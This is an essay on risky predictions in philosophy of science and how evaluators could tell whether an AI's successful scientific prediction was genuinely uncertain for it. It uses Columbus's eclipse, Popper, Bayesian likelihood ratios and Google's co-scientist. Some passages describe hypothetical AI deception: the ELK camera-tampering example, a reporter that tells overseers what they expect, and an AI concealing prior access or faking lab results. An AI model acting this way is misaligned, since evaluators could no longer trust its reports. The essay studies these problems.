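# Certifying that a prediction was risky for the AI that made it

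## Risky predictions and theorists who already know the answer

A theory gains credit when someone uses it to predict something unexpected and the prediction comes true. How much credit it deserves depends on how easily the prediction could have failed. The person making the prediction may judge that very differently from the people hearing it. The lunar eclipse of 1504 is an old example.

In June 1503 Christopher Columbus beached his two remaining ships in Jamaica. The islanders fed him and his crew for six months, then stopped because they were dissatisfied with what the Spaniards could offer in trade. Columbus had a set of astronomical tables by Abraham Zacuto of Salamanca, covering the years 1475 to 1506, and found in it that a total eclipse of the moon was only days away. He called a meeting with the local leader for the day of the eclipse. He announced that his God was angry at the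 way the islanders were treating the crew and would show it by making the moon rise red. On the evening of 29 February 1504 (already 1 March in Europe) the moon rose and darkened. According to his son Ferdinand, the people ran to the ships with provisions and begged Columbus to intercede for them. He withdrew to his cabin, timed the eclipse with an hourglass, and came out shortly before the moon began to reappear to tell them that God would forgive them.

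To the audience this was about as bold as a forecast can be, and in some retellings part of the crowd jeered at it beforehand, but for Columbus it was nearly safe. Clouds or a mistake in the tables could have spoiled it. He could also have got the hour wrong, since the almanac gave its times for a place in Europe and he did not know how far west he was. From this same eclipse he worked out that Jamaica lay 7 hours and 15 minutes from Cádiz, when the true figure is 4 hours and 44 minutes. But he risked nothing on the claim that God was angry, because the eclipse was coming either way and he would have expected it just as firmly if he had thought heaven was indifferent to him. So the eclipse was good evidence that Zacuto's tables were accurate, but to anyone who knew about the tables it was no evidence at all of divine anger. The islanders' mistake was reasonable, because they didn't know that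 Columbus had another way of knowing the eclipse was coming.

### Popper's demand

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known statement of the idea that a theory should make risky predictions. In *Science*, a lecture about his early work, Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he began to wonder what separated Einstein's theory of relativity from three other theories then in fashion: Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". Admirers of those three theories saw confirmation everywhere. Popper once described to Adler the case of a child that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

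Popper came to object that such theories fitted anything. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. An Adlerian could say that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that the second needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. A Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper could think of no behaviour that would count against either theory.

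Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicts that the sun bends starlight passing close to it, so that stars near the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. Daylight normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a solar eclipse, photograph the same stars again at night, and measure the difference. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory, and that was the result that, in Popper's words, "everybody before Einstein would have expected".

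Popper drew from the contrast the rule that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, where, "unenlightened by the theory in question, we should have expected an event" incompatible with the theory. A prediction is therefore risky if someone who did not accept the theory behind it would have expected it to fail.

Popper did not think that surviving such a test makes a theory probable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, he accepted David Hume's case against inductive reasoning, and so allowed only that scientists may tentatively accept a theory that has survived. The idea that a surprising success is a reason to believe a theory is older than Popper. In the nineteenth century William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck and so must be true. John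 Stuart Mill disagreed, writing that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". Whewell surely claimed too much, since a false theory can get a surprising result right. But Mill's sneer does not refute the weaker claim that a correct prediction is some evidence for a theory when the only likely way to get the result right was to have a theory that is at least partly true. That condition was not met in Jamaica, where there was another likely way to get the result right.

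### Whose expectations?

Popper's rule depends on what "we" should have expected without the new theory, and he did not say who "we" are. This hardly mattered in 1919, because Einstein, Eddington and their critics had learned much the same physics and nobody had a photograph of the shifted stars. Without the new theory, they would all have expected roughly the same thing. Popper conceded in a footnote that "everybody" was a slight oversimplification, since about half of the effect follows from classical physics if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. A physicist who held that view would have expected half the shift. Einstein's figure would still have seemed risky to that physicist, but the fact that the stars had moved at all would have been no great surprise.

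Without their belief in an angry God, the islanders would have expected an ordinary moon, but Columbus would still have expected an eclipse because he had read about it in the tables. His forecast therefore passes Popper's test if the islanders' expectations count and fails if his own do. Popper's wording doesn't settle whose expectations to use.

"Expected" is also imprecise, because people expect things more or less strongly. Philosophers and statisticians therefore speak of a *credence*, a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a woman is about to watch a recording of last night's football match. She has avoided the news and thinks the home side is slightly stronger, so her credence that it won is perhaps 0.6. Her brother saw the score on his phone that morning, and his credence is 0.99 because he might have misread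 it. Both credences are reasonable, because a credence depends on the information a person has. If the brother now "predicts" a home win and offers it as proof of his theory about the new goalkeeper, his sister will be impressed only until she learns that he had already seen the score.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, moved the question away from people's expectations. Contrary to Popper, he thought that scientists do not drop a theory because a fact contradicts it, but call the fact an anomaly and carry on. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk for the BBC, Lakatos (1973) argued that we should compare whole research programmes, each with a core of laws that its scientists defend and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust to protect it. Good programmes all predict novel facts, which nobody had dreamt of or which earlier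 or rival programmes contradicted.

His example was the return of a comet. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, the popular view was that comets were warnings from an angry God, while a little-known theory of Kepler's had them travelling in straight lines. Neither gave anyone a reason to expect a comet to return. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that one would return decades later, and it did, after both men were dead. Columbus had also foretold an event in the sky to people who took such events for signs of God's anger. But Halley had no almanac that listed the returns of comets. He calculated the date from the theory that the comet would test, and he could have been badly wrong.

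Lakatos's standard partly answers the question Popper left open. Lakatos judged novelty by what the rival theories imply, and he insisted that a theory's scientific value does not depend on the mind that created it. (Some later philosophers asked instead whether the theorist had built the theory to fit the fact; if not, the fact is "use-novel".) The standard gives the right result for Jamaica, because Zacuto's tables are a rival to the theory of an angry God and already predicted the eclipse, so the eclipse was not novel. But only someone who knows that the tables exist can apply the standard this way, and the islanders did not know about them and Columbus had every reason not to tell them.

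### When the theorist is an AI

An AI could be in Columbus's position. Suppose it proposes a new theory of superconductivity and derives from it that a compound nobody is known to have made will conduct electricity without resistance at a certain temperature. Its *evaluators*, the people or systems that judge the theory and see whether the prediction comes true, think this very unlikely. They make the compound, and it superconducts. If the AI could have reached the result only through its theory, they have good reason to take the theory seriously. But it may have found the measurement in an obscure thesis, or simulated the compound with ordinary physics and then devised a new theory to fit the answer. The evaluators would see the same unlikely prediction come true in every case. The AI doesn't have to be scheming like Columbus, since a system may absorb a result in training and later produce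 it without any record of its source.

Human theorists can cheat in the same way, but the problem is worse with an AI because of the gap in knowledge between it and its evaluators. A physicist's colleagues have a fair idea of what the physicist has read and can calculate, whereas an AI may have read far more than any of its evaluators and be able to work out things they cannot follow. People already worry about physics that humans cannot understand, or simply do not, and *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026) is a feature in the magazine *Physics World* on the subject.

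A mild version of the puzzle came up in early 2025. A team at Imperial College London under the microbiologist José Penadés had spent years working out how certain mobile pieces of DNA move between bacterial species. The pieces hijack the tails of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Before the team published this, Penadés put the problem to "co-scientist", a Google system in which several AI agents generate hypotheses and debate them. The system took two days, according to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*. The team's own paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had found in the laboratory.

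Penadés wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not, according to the press report in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Scientists spent 10 years on a superbug mystery*. But the system could have reached the answer from published work, because it had the team's 2023 paper on how this family of DNA elements steals phage tails. At the time, the researchers believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements could also use tails floating outside the cell. The AI may simply have overlooked the restriction that had held the researchers up. Penadés himself remarked that everything had already been in print, in different pieces, and that the system had put the pieces together. That is a real achievement, but a hypothesis that looked astonishing to someone who remembered the years of laboratory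 work may have been a short step for a system that had the right paper, and we can't tell how short from the hypothesis alone.

Penadés asked the company. Evaluators could also ask the AI how sure it was before the result came in. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, asking a model what it thinks is the most common way to find out what it knows. But it is hard to tell whether the answer reports what the AI believed.

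That difficulty is an instance of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes about things its evaluators cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named and set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible course of action and picks one whose footage looks good to its human overseers. Some courses of action would look good only because they involve tampering with the camera, and an AI that can predict the doctored footage must in some sense have registered the tampering. The overseers therefore train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on easy cases, where they are confident of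 the answer. Two different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the "human simulator" gives the answer a human would reach from the same footage. Their answers differ only when the humans are wrong, which is when the overseers need the truth. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training will favour the simulator.

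If the AI in the superconductor example had been nearly certain of the result all along, a direct translator asked how likely the AI had thought it would reply with something like 0.97. A human simulator would give the estimate that the evaluators would have reached from what they could see, which is "very unlikely". An honest reporter would give the same answer for an AI that really had been in doubt. The questions that Christiano and colleagues had in mind also concern plain facts about the outside world, such as where a diamond is. How sure the AI was is a fact about the AI, and even in the easiest case the evaluators have no photograph of it to check the answer against.

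Can evaluators certify that an AI was uncertain whether its prediction would come true, when the most direct evidence of what it believed is its own testimony? If they cannot rely on that testimony, can they instead use the AI's behaviour, its internal activations, the incentives it faces or limits on the information it receives?

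## What it means for a prediction to be uncertain for the AI

Suppose the AI in the superconductor example announces its prediction, and the evaluators want to be sure that it was uncertain of the outcome. Call the new theory T, and call the predicted outcome (the compound superconducts at the stated temperature) E. Write P for the AI's credences at the moment it makes the prediction. P(E) is then its credence in E, and P(E | not-T) is its credence in E on the supposition that T is false. "Uncertain" could mean any of five things:

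1. *Low current credence.* P(E) is low. Taking everything it believes into account, including its own theory, the AI doubts that the compound will superconduct.
2. *Low credence if the theory is false.* P(E | not-T) is low. The AI may expect the compound to superconduct, but only because it believes T.
3. *Low baseline credence.* The AI would have a low credence in E if it did not have T.
4. *Use-novelty.* The AI did not use E, or any information about E, in building T.
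5. *No prior access.* The AI did not already know E, and could not have worked it out from its other information without relying on T. Working it out includes finding good reason to expect E as well as proving it.

These can easily differ, and an evaluator who certifies the wrong one will reject good theories or accept answers that the AI already had.

### Confident theorists

Evaluators can learn the AI's current credence in E by asking for it, if the AI answers honestly. But they shouldn't require that credence to be low, because a theorist who believes a theory expects its predictions to come true. By a well-known account, Einstein said that if Eddington had found no shift in the stars, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. If a risky prediction had to be one its author doubted, Einstein's confidence alone would have made the 1919 expedition a poor test of relativity.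 Popper's rule avoids this problem because it concerns what people should have expected without the theory.

A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Suppose E is certain to happen if T is true. Then

P(E) = P(T) + P(not-T) × P(E | not-T).

The first term is the AI's credence that its theory is right. The rest is its credence that the theory is wrong and the compound superconducts anyway. Suppose one AI is 90% sure of T and sees only a 2% chance of superconductivity if T is wrong. Its credence in E is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.902. Suppose another AI has simulated the compound with ordinary physics and gives it a 90% chance of superconducting even if T is wrong. It made up T afterwards to fit the answer and is only 2% sure of it. Its credence in E is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9, which is also 0.902.

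Both AIs would honestly answer "about 90%". If the evaluators required low current credence, they would reject both, even though the AI that believes its theory is the kind of theorist they are looking for.

A low answer would be informative because, when T guarantees E, the formula implies that P(E | not-T) can't be higher than P(E). An AI that honestly puts E at 5% must therefore put it at 5% or lower on the supposition that T is false. But P(T) can't be higher than P(E) either, so this AI also gives its own theory a credence of at most 5%. Some useful systems may work like that, proposing long shots for others to test. A rule that certified only long shots, though, would exclude every theory that its author had good reason to believe.

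### Supposing the theory false, and taking it away

The credence in E if T is false does separate the two AIs, since it is 0.02 for the one that believes its theory and 0.9 for the one that ran the simulation. It also has the advantage of depending only on the AI's present credences, since it equals P(E and not-T) divided by P(not-T).

That calculation is impossible for a theorist who is completely certain of T, because it requires dividing by zero, and it is unreliable for one who is nearly certain. If an AI gives T a credence of 0.999, P(E | not-T) depends entirely on how the AI divides the remaining 0.001, which it may never have thought about.

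Another difficulty is that "T is false" includes cases where only one constant in T is slightly off. Einstein could have doubted a detail of his equations and still thought that any reasonable replacement would predict about the same bending of starlight. His credence in the shift, supposing the theory false, would then have been high, even though he could only have reached the figure through his own ideas. To get a useful number, the evaluators would have to ask the AI to suppose that T and all its close variants are false, and someone would have to decide which variants count as close.

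The AI's baseline credence in E is the credence it would have if it had never come across the theory T, whereas P(E | not-T) is its present credence in E on the supposition that T is false. The two can differ. Suppose the AI used to accept an older theory that also predicts E, but its work on T convinced it that the older theory is hopeless. If it now supposes that T is false, it has no idea what to expect and gives E a credence of 0.1. If it had never come across T, it would still hold the older theory and give E a credence of 0.9. The prediction was therefore not risky by Popper's standard, because someone without the new theory would have expected it to succeed. Baseline credence is the better thing to certify because P(E | not-T) makes this prediction look risky, though P(E | not-T) is the closest substitute among the AI's present credences.

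A drawback of baseline credence is that it is counterfactual. It is the credence the AI would have without its theory, and the actual AI may not contain it anywhere. Similarly, a woman who speaks French knows what *pamplemousse* means, but nothing in her head records what she would have guessed if she had never learned the language.

Eliciting latent knowledge becomes harder if the AI has never worked out its baseline credence, because even a perfect direct translator then has nothing to translate. The AI could estimate the figure, but it would be predicting the credence of a hypothetical version of itself without the theory, and could be honest and wrong. Evaluators can sometimes run such a version, because a fresh copy of the model doesn't have a theory that exists only in the notes of one working session. But the copy may think of the theory again, and if the AI learned the theory in training,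 the copy will have it too.

### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers met a similar counterfactual when they tried to explain how an already known fact can support a new theory. Long before Einstein, astronomers knew that Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists count this in its favour.

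The standard Bayesian account, which treats support as a change in credence, seems to imply that a fact someone already knows can't support a hypothesis. On this account, evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* when *h* is more probable given *e* than it is alone, or p(h | e) > p(h). But if someone is already certain of *e*, then p(e) = 1, and supposing *e* adds nothing to what that person believes. So p(h | e) = p(h), and *e* gives *h* no support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour pressed this difficulty in 1980, and it became known as the problem of old evidence.

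Colin Howson proposed in 1984 to replace *p* with another probability function, *p\**, chosen as if *e* were not known. Suppose that a physicist who had never heard of Mercury's odd motion would give relativity a credence of 0.2, and would think the motion certain if relativity is true and only 5% likely if it is false. Then *p\**(*e*) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24, and *p\**(*h* | *e*) is 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.83. On these figures, the motion raises the credence in relativity from 0.2 to about 0.83, so it again counts as evidence for relativity.

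This imaginary physicist can't be ignorant of the fact about Mercury alone. That fact follows from the planet's observed positions and a calculation of where Newton's theory puts it, so someone who knows both can work it out again. We therefore have to remove at least one of them from what the physicist knows. A physicist without the observations knows less about Mercury than astronomers did in 1800, while one without the calculation no longer knows what Newton's theory implies and can't compare it with Einstein's. Logic doesn't determine which to remove, and p*(e) may depend on the choice.

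To find the baseline credence, we remove the theory T from the AI's beliefs, where Howson removed the evidence, and we face the same problem of deciding what else to remove. After adopting T, an AI may change its mind about a dozen other compounds, dismiss some old measurements as faulty, and run simulations it would not otherwise have considered. A sensible rule is to remove whatever depends on T for its support and keep whatever has its own evidence, even if T led the AI to look for it. We would then keep a simulation based on ordinary physics or a measurement from an obscure thesis. If either one makes E likely, the baseline credence is high and the prediction was safe.

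Removing too much of the predictor's knowledge would make safe predictions look risky. Columbus took his forecast of the 1504 eclipse from an almanac, but presented it as a sign of God's anger. If we removed the almanac along with the claim about God, his forecast would look very bold. Howson's function would likewise make an AI's prediction look risky even if the AI had already seen the outcome, because the function is designed to leave out such knowledge. That is appropriate for judging whether a fact supports a theory, no matter who knew the fact, but not for judging whether this theorist had another way of getting the answer.

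### Using a fact and being able to derive it

Mercury also shows why use-novelty is separate from uncertainty. According to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein did not use the planet's known behaviour to construct his theory. If so, the fact was use-novel for relativity, even though Einstein had no doubt about it. Similarly, an AI could build its theory without using the thesis that reports the measurement and still know the measurement.

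A theory doesn't always lose support from the facts used to build it. Ronald Giere argued that it does, because those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson answered with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a thousand tickets, replacing each one, and 600 are black. The hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets are black is built entirely from the draws, and the draws support it very well. They could easily have come out differently, and then we would have had a different hypothesis. So evaluators can use use-novelty to learn something about how a theory came about, but not as a substitute for a fact about what the AI expected.

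The demand for no prior access is too strict, because a person can be uncertain about something they have the means to work out. Most people don't know whether 8,051 is prime, for example, although anyone who can multiply could find out (it is 83 × 97). Without a limit on time or computing power, the demand would rule out almost every prediction, since a system that knew the accepted laws of physics and could calculate forever could derive the properties of nearly any material. The test has to be what the AI could have derived with the time and computing power it had. Even then, an AI that could have derived the answer may not have done so, and its prediction would still have been risky for it. Evaluators would find it hard to tell this AI from one that did the derivation and didn't disclose it.

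### The co-scientist's hypothesis

Google's co-scientist, which reproduced the Imperial College team's unpublished finding, is a real case on which to try the five meanings. The finding concerns pieces of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA into them. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), the paper that the system had, showed that a cf-PICI makes its own small heads, packs its DNA into them and takes only the tail from a phage.

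The unpublished work set out to explain why the team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species, including one in seven species from five genera, when a tail usually fits only one species of bacteria, or even one strain. The team suspected that loose tails outside the cell were the explanation. They tested this in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) by mixing tailless heads released by the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from phages that infect *E. coli*. The resulting hybrids could carry the DNA into other species, depending on which tail they had acquired.

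The co-scientist's top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of various phages. Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa described its output in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*. Penadés said the system had the final picture right and also suggested looking at the two proteins that join head to tail, which do turn out to matter. But its output didn't cover how or when the heads meet the tails, and when the team pressed it on that, Penadés said, the reply was "crap". The blogger at thinkmicrobe, a microbial ecology blog, wrote in *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* that the system's hypotheses read more like research directions, and admitted to being unable to judge how risky they were in Popper's sense.

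To judge whether a prediction was uncertain for the AI, we have to separate the theory from the outcome. Let T be the claim that cf-PICIs spread between species by using the tails of different phages. Let E be the result of the mixing experiment, that heads from one species and tails from another transfer the DNA when combined.

The public accounts do not establish the system's current credence in E. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which hypotheses compete and receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. The top-rated hypothesis has done better than its rivals, but the system might give it a credence of 0.9 or 0.3. It is also unclear whose credence we should ask about, since one agent generates the hypotheses, another criticises them and a third ranks them.

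The credence in E if T is false was presumably low, but that condition is too easy to meet. According to T, the heads use foreign tails, and E is little more than an observation of them doing so. Anyone who supposes that T is false will doubt E, however much they know. When a theory hardly goes beyond the outcome it predicts, P(E | not-T) will be low for every theorist, so it can't distinguish one who risked being wrong from one who already knew the outcome.

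Baseline credence is harder to settle. The hypothesis is a short inference from three published facts: cf-PICIs need only tails, they occur in many species, and the tail determines which species a particle can enter. Penadés reconstructed the system's reasoning in much this way. If we removed the hypothesis and left the facts, the system might infer it again. Its baseline credence would then be low at the start of its two days of work and perhaps much higher at the end, even though it had learned nothing new from outside.

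There is some evidence that the step was not obvious. Penadés's team had the facts for years and missed it. When their strains produced packed heads but no transfer, they didn't consider that the heads might lack tails. They blamed the recipient bacteria and tried one recipient after another. According to thinkmicrobe, the team also gave the same information to seven other AI systems, and none proposed the idea. But those systems answered in minutes, while the co-scientist had days. Penadés also recalled that one of them, asked after the team had posted its paper online, found the paper and still gave the wrong answer. If a system can miss the idea even after finding the paper, its failure without the paper is weak evidence that the step was hard. However, Penadés and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis that they drew from their earlier findings before testing it.

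The case best satisfies the criterion of use-novelty. Costa explained that the team had kept the work secret because they wanted to patent it, so the system could not have built its hypothesis from the mixing experiment. In that sense, Gottweis and colleagues are right that it proposed the mechanism independently. But the spread of cf-PICIs across species was not use-novel, because the team had asked the system to explain it and the hypothesis was designed to fit it.

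The case fails on prior access because the pieces were all in print, which is why Penadés called the problem a lucky one for the test. The system did not predict that the heads leave the cell without tails and find them afterwards, which is the part the published pieces helped with least. If it had predicted that too, its success would have been much harder to attribute to the papers it had.

Penadés tried the same kind of test with another unpublished result, about why plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, lack the short sequences that would let phages carry them. His team thinks that plasmids do better by not moving too much. The system's hypotheses were "pretty cool, but they were wrong", he said, and he blamed the literature, most of which treats plasmids as selfish elements that spread whenever they can. A system that follows the literature can evidently be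 misled by it, so the cf-PICI hypothesis could have failed too. But the risk was largely that the published facts might suggest a wrong hypothesis, so the success of the cf-PICI hypothesis was mainly evidence about those facts.

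## How much the AI's prior knowledge weakens a successful prediction

In *State of the field*, a survey of philosophical work on prediction, Douglas and Magnus (2013) imagine three scientists. The first predicts something new from a theory, tests it and turns out to be right. The second collects evidence and then alters a theory to fit it. The third secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly predicts that the same evidence will turn up, which it does. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated by claiming more support for the theory than it has.

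An AI with prior access can give its evaluators the same false impression, even unintentionally. They usually won't know whether it had access, but they can still work out how much evidence a successful prediction provides given that uncertainty.

### Theory, access or luck

Suppose again that an AI has proposed a theory T of superconductivity and announced its prediction E, that a certain compound will superconduct. The evaluators have heard the prediction but haven't made the compound yet. If E comes true, there are three possible explanations. T may be true. T may be false, but the AI had prior access, which gave it other good grounds for expecting E. Or T may be false, and the AI had no such grounds and was lucky.

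Let k be the probability that the AI had prior access if T is false. Let q be the probability that E comes true by luck if T is false and the AI had no access. Both are the evaluators' own probabilities. Assume that T entails E, so that E is certain if T is true. Assume also that an AI with access announces the outcome it has access to, so that E is certain in that case too. If T is false, the prediction then succeeds with probability k + (1 − k)q, because either the AI had access or it didn't and got lucky. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of success if T is true divided by the probability of success if T is false:

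likelihood ratio = 1 / (k + (1 − k)q).

By Bayes's theorem, the evaluators should multiply their odds on T by this ratio when they see E come true. Suppose they start with a credence of 0.10 in T (odds of 1 to 9) and put q at 0.05. If they are certain that the AI had no access, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. Their odds become 20 to 9 and their credence 20/29, or about 0.69. The table gives the results for other values of k, and for a bolder prediction with a 0.1% chance of coming true by luck.

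| k | Ratio if q = 0.05 | New credence in T | Ratio if q = 0.001 | New credence in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.69 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 0.65 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.43 | 9.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.18 |

When k is 0.1 and q is 0.05, a success should leave the evaluators with a credence of 0.43 that T is true, 0.39 that T is false and the AI had access, and 0.18 that the AI just got lucky. The evaluators first thought access was unlikely, but it now explains the success much better than luck does, because an AI with access was certain to be right.

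Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, but correcting either one doesn't change the results much. If T made E only 90% likely, the numerator would be 0.9 instead of 1. An AI with access can also be wrong, as Columbus would have been if his tables had contained a mistake. If access gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the denominator would be 0.8k + (1 − k)q.

The AI's access matters even though a fact can support a theory when the theorist already knew it, as Mercury's motion supports relativity. The starting credence of 0.10 is the one the evaluators have after hearing the announcement. If they are sure that the AI had access, they learn from the announcement that the compound superconducts, so the 0.10 already includes whatever support T gets from fitting that fact. They then learn nothing new when they make the compound, and the ratio is 1.

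Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, apply similar reasoning to a hypothetical murder case that closely follows a real one from California. Police arrest a man running from a park with the victim's blood on his clothes. He says he only witnessed the murder and that the killer was Samoan. Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. Another bloodstain from the scene has a DNA profile about 300 times more likely to come from a Samoan than from someone of another group.

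Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty man who hadn't seen the DNA report would have a 5% chance of naming a Samoan, and that one who had seen it would certainly do so. In their model, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 36% if he hadn't seen the report, over 90% if he had, and 84% if nobody knows whether he had. They conclude that it makes no difference in itself whether a theory or the evidence came first. The order matters here because it affects what the defendant could have known when he told his story.

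### How good a certificate has to be

A certificate that the AI had no prior access doesn't have to be perfect. When q is 0.05, a 1% chance of access lowers the evaluators' final credence only from 0.69 to 0.65. But k has to be small compared with q for the evaluators to get nearly the full benefit of a surprising prediction, so more surprising predictions need better certificates. If k equals q, the ratio is about half of what it would be without any chance of access. For the bolder prediction in the table, a 1% chance of access cuts the ratio from 1,000 to 91. However surprising a prediction is, its ratio can't exceed 1/k.

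Evaluators also have to count every attempt when they estimate q. Douglas and Magnus recall the philosopher Eric Barnes's argument that if enough people try to forecast coin tosses, someone who succeeds looks like a lottery winner. A single AI can also make many attempts. If it drafts 14 false theories and each has an independent 5% chance of making a correct prediction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. Evaluators who see only the successful theory and put q at 0.05 will greatly overrate it.

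Asking for more predictions helps much only if the AI would need separate access to each outcome. Suppose k is 0.1 and q is 0.05 for each prediction, and access to one outcome makes access to the others no more likely. Three successes then raise the evaluators' credence from 0.10 to about 0.97. But a single obscure thesis may list the measurements for all three compounds. An AI that had read it would get every prediction right, so the probability that n predictions all succeed if T is false is k + (1 − k)qⁿ. That is never less than k, so the total ratio can't exceed 1/k. With k at 0.1, the limit is 10, which gives a credence of at most about 0.53. The second success already raises the evaluators' credence to about 0.52, and all later successes together add less than 0.01.

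This depends on a reasonable estimate of k. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that evaluators may not know whether a theorist used the data to build the theory, and that someone may deceive them about it. An AI that hid its access to the data well enough to keep the evaluators' estimate of k near zero would get nearly full credit.

Dellsén's main argument concerns another possible explanation of a success, that someone faked the result. Scientists who have already published a prediction have a motive to fake data that confirm it. Those who devise a theory to fit existing data had no such motive when they collected the data. Evaluators who make and measure the compound themselves can largely ignore this possibility, but if the AI runs the laboratory, they have to allow for tampering as well as prior access.

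### Ninety-nine coin tosses

A long enough run of successes does rule out luck. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) gives the best-known argument that this makes prediction more valuable than fitting a theory to known facts. In its example, one subject watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Nearly everyone gives that prediction a probability of about 1/2. Another subject predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the 100th, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be correct. Most people are then almost certain that the 100th toss will be heads.

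Maher's explanation is that the 99 correct forecasts show that the subject has a reliable method. Let R be the statement that the method is completely reliable, and assume, as Maher does for simplicity, that the only alternative is guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or less than two chances in 10³⁰. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we should conclude that the method is reliable because

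P(R) ≫ (1/2)⁹⁹ × (1 − P(R)),

where ≫ means "is much greater than". Someone who began by giving R one chance in a billion billion should, after 99 correct forecasts, think it more than 600 billion times as probable as luck.

Maher also proves a general result. Success makes R more probable when nobody has told the subject the outcomes, because a reliable method is more likely than guesswork to get them right. If the subject has seen the outcomes, success is no evidence for R, since even a guesser could repeat them. The more probable R is, the more confident we can be in the part of the hypothesis that is still untested. The proof needs 12 assumptions, by Dellsén's count, and Maher shows how the result can fail without some of them. For example, an experimenter might toss the coin 100 times beforehand and ask for a forecast only if the last toss was tails. A subject who forecasts heads for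 that toss will then be wrong, even after 99 successes.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, whose 1871 table of 62 chemical elements had gaps for elements that nobody had discovered. Chemists had been sceptical of looking for such patterns, and when John Newlands presented an earlier scheme in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. But once chemists had found two of the missing elements, with the properties Mendeleev had described, they expected to find a third. Maher argues that two more elements on top of 62 can't explain this change, and that chemists had come to trust Mendeleev's method. Douglas and Magnus are less sure, since historians still disagree about how much the predictions persuaded anyone. In any case, prior access was hardly a worry, because Mendeleev couldn't have looked up the properties of an element that no chemist had found.

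In the coin example, access is a serious worry because someone who has seen the tosses can also state the results reliably. Suppose we think there is one chance in a million that the subject secretly watched a recording of the first 99 tosses, and one in a billion that the subject can forecast coin tosses. After 99 correct results, luck is a negligible explanation, but secret viewing is still a thousand times as probable as forecasting. The recording doesn't show the 100th toss, so the probability of heads is barely above 1/2. Maher's reader is nearly certain of heads only because the story rules out secret viewing.

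Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Both subjects now say that the 100th will continue the pattern, and it seems to make little or no difference which of them had seen the earlier tosses. People can see for themselves what connects the results, so they don't need a successful forecaster to assure them that something does. Similarly, evaluators who can judge a theory's merits directly have less need to know what the AI knew. (John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that even on Maher's account the order of theory and evidence has no scientifically significant role.)

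### The archer

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer, whose aim may be good or bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White asks why a theorist selected a theory that entails a certain fact. The theorist may have designed the theory to entail the fact, or the selection may have been "reliably aimed at the truth". The theory's success is evidence of good aim if we know that the theorist did not design it to fit the fact, but not if the theorist did, because a poor theorist can also fit a theory to a known fact.

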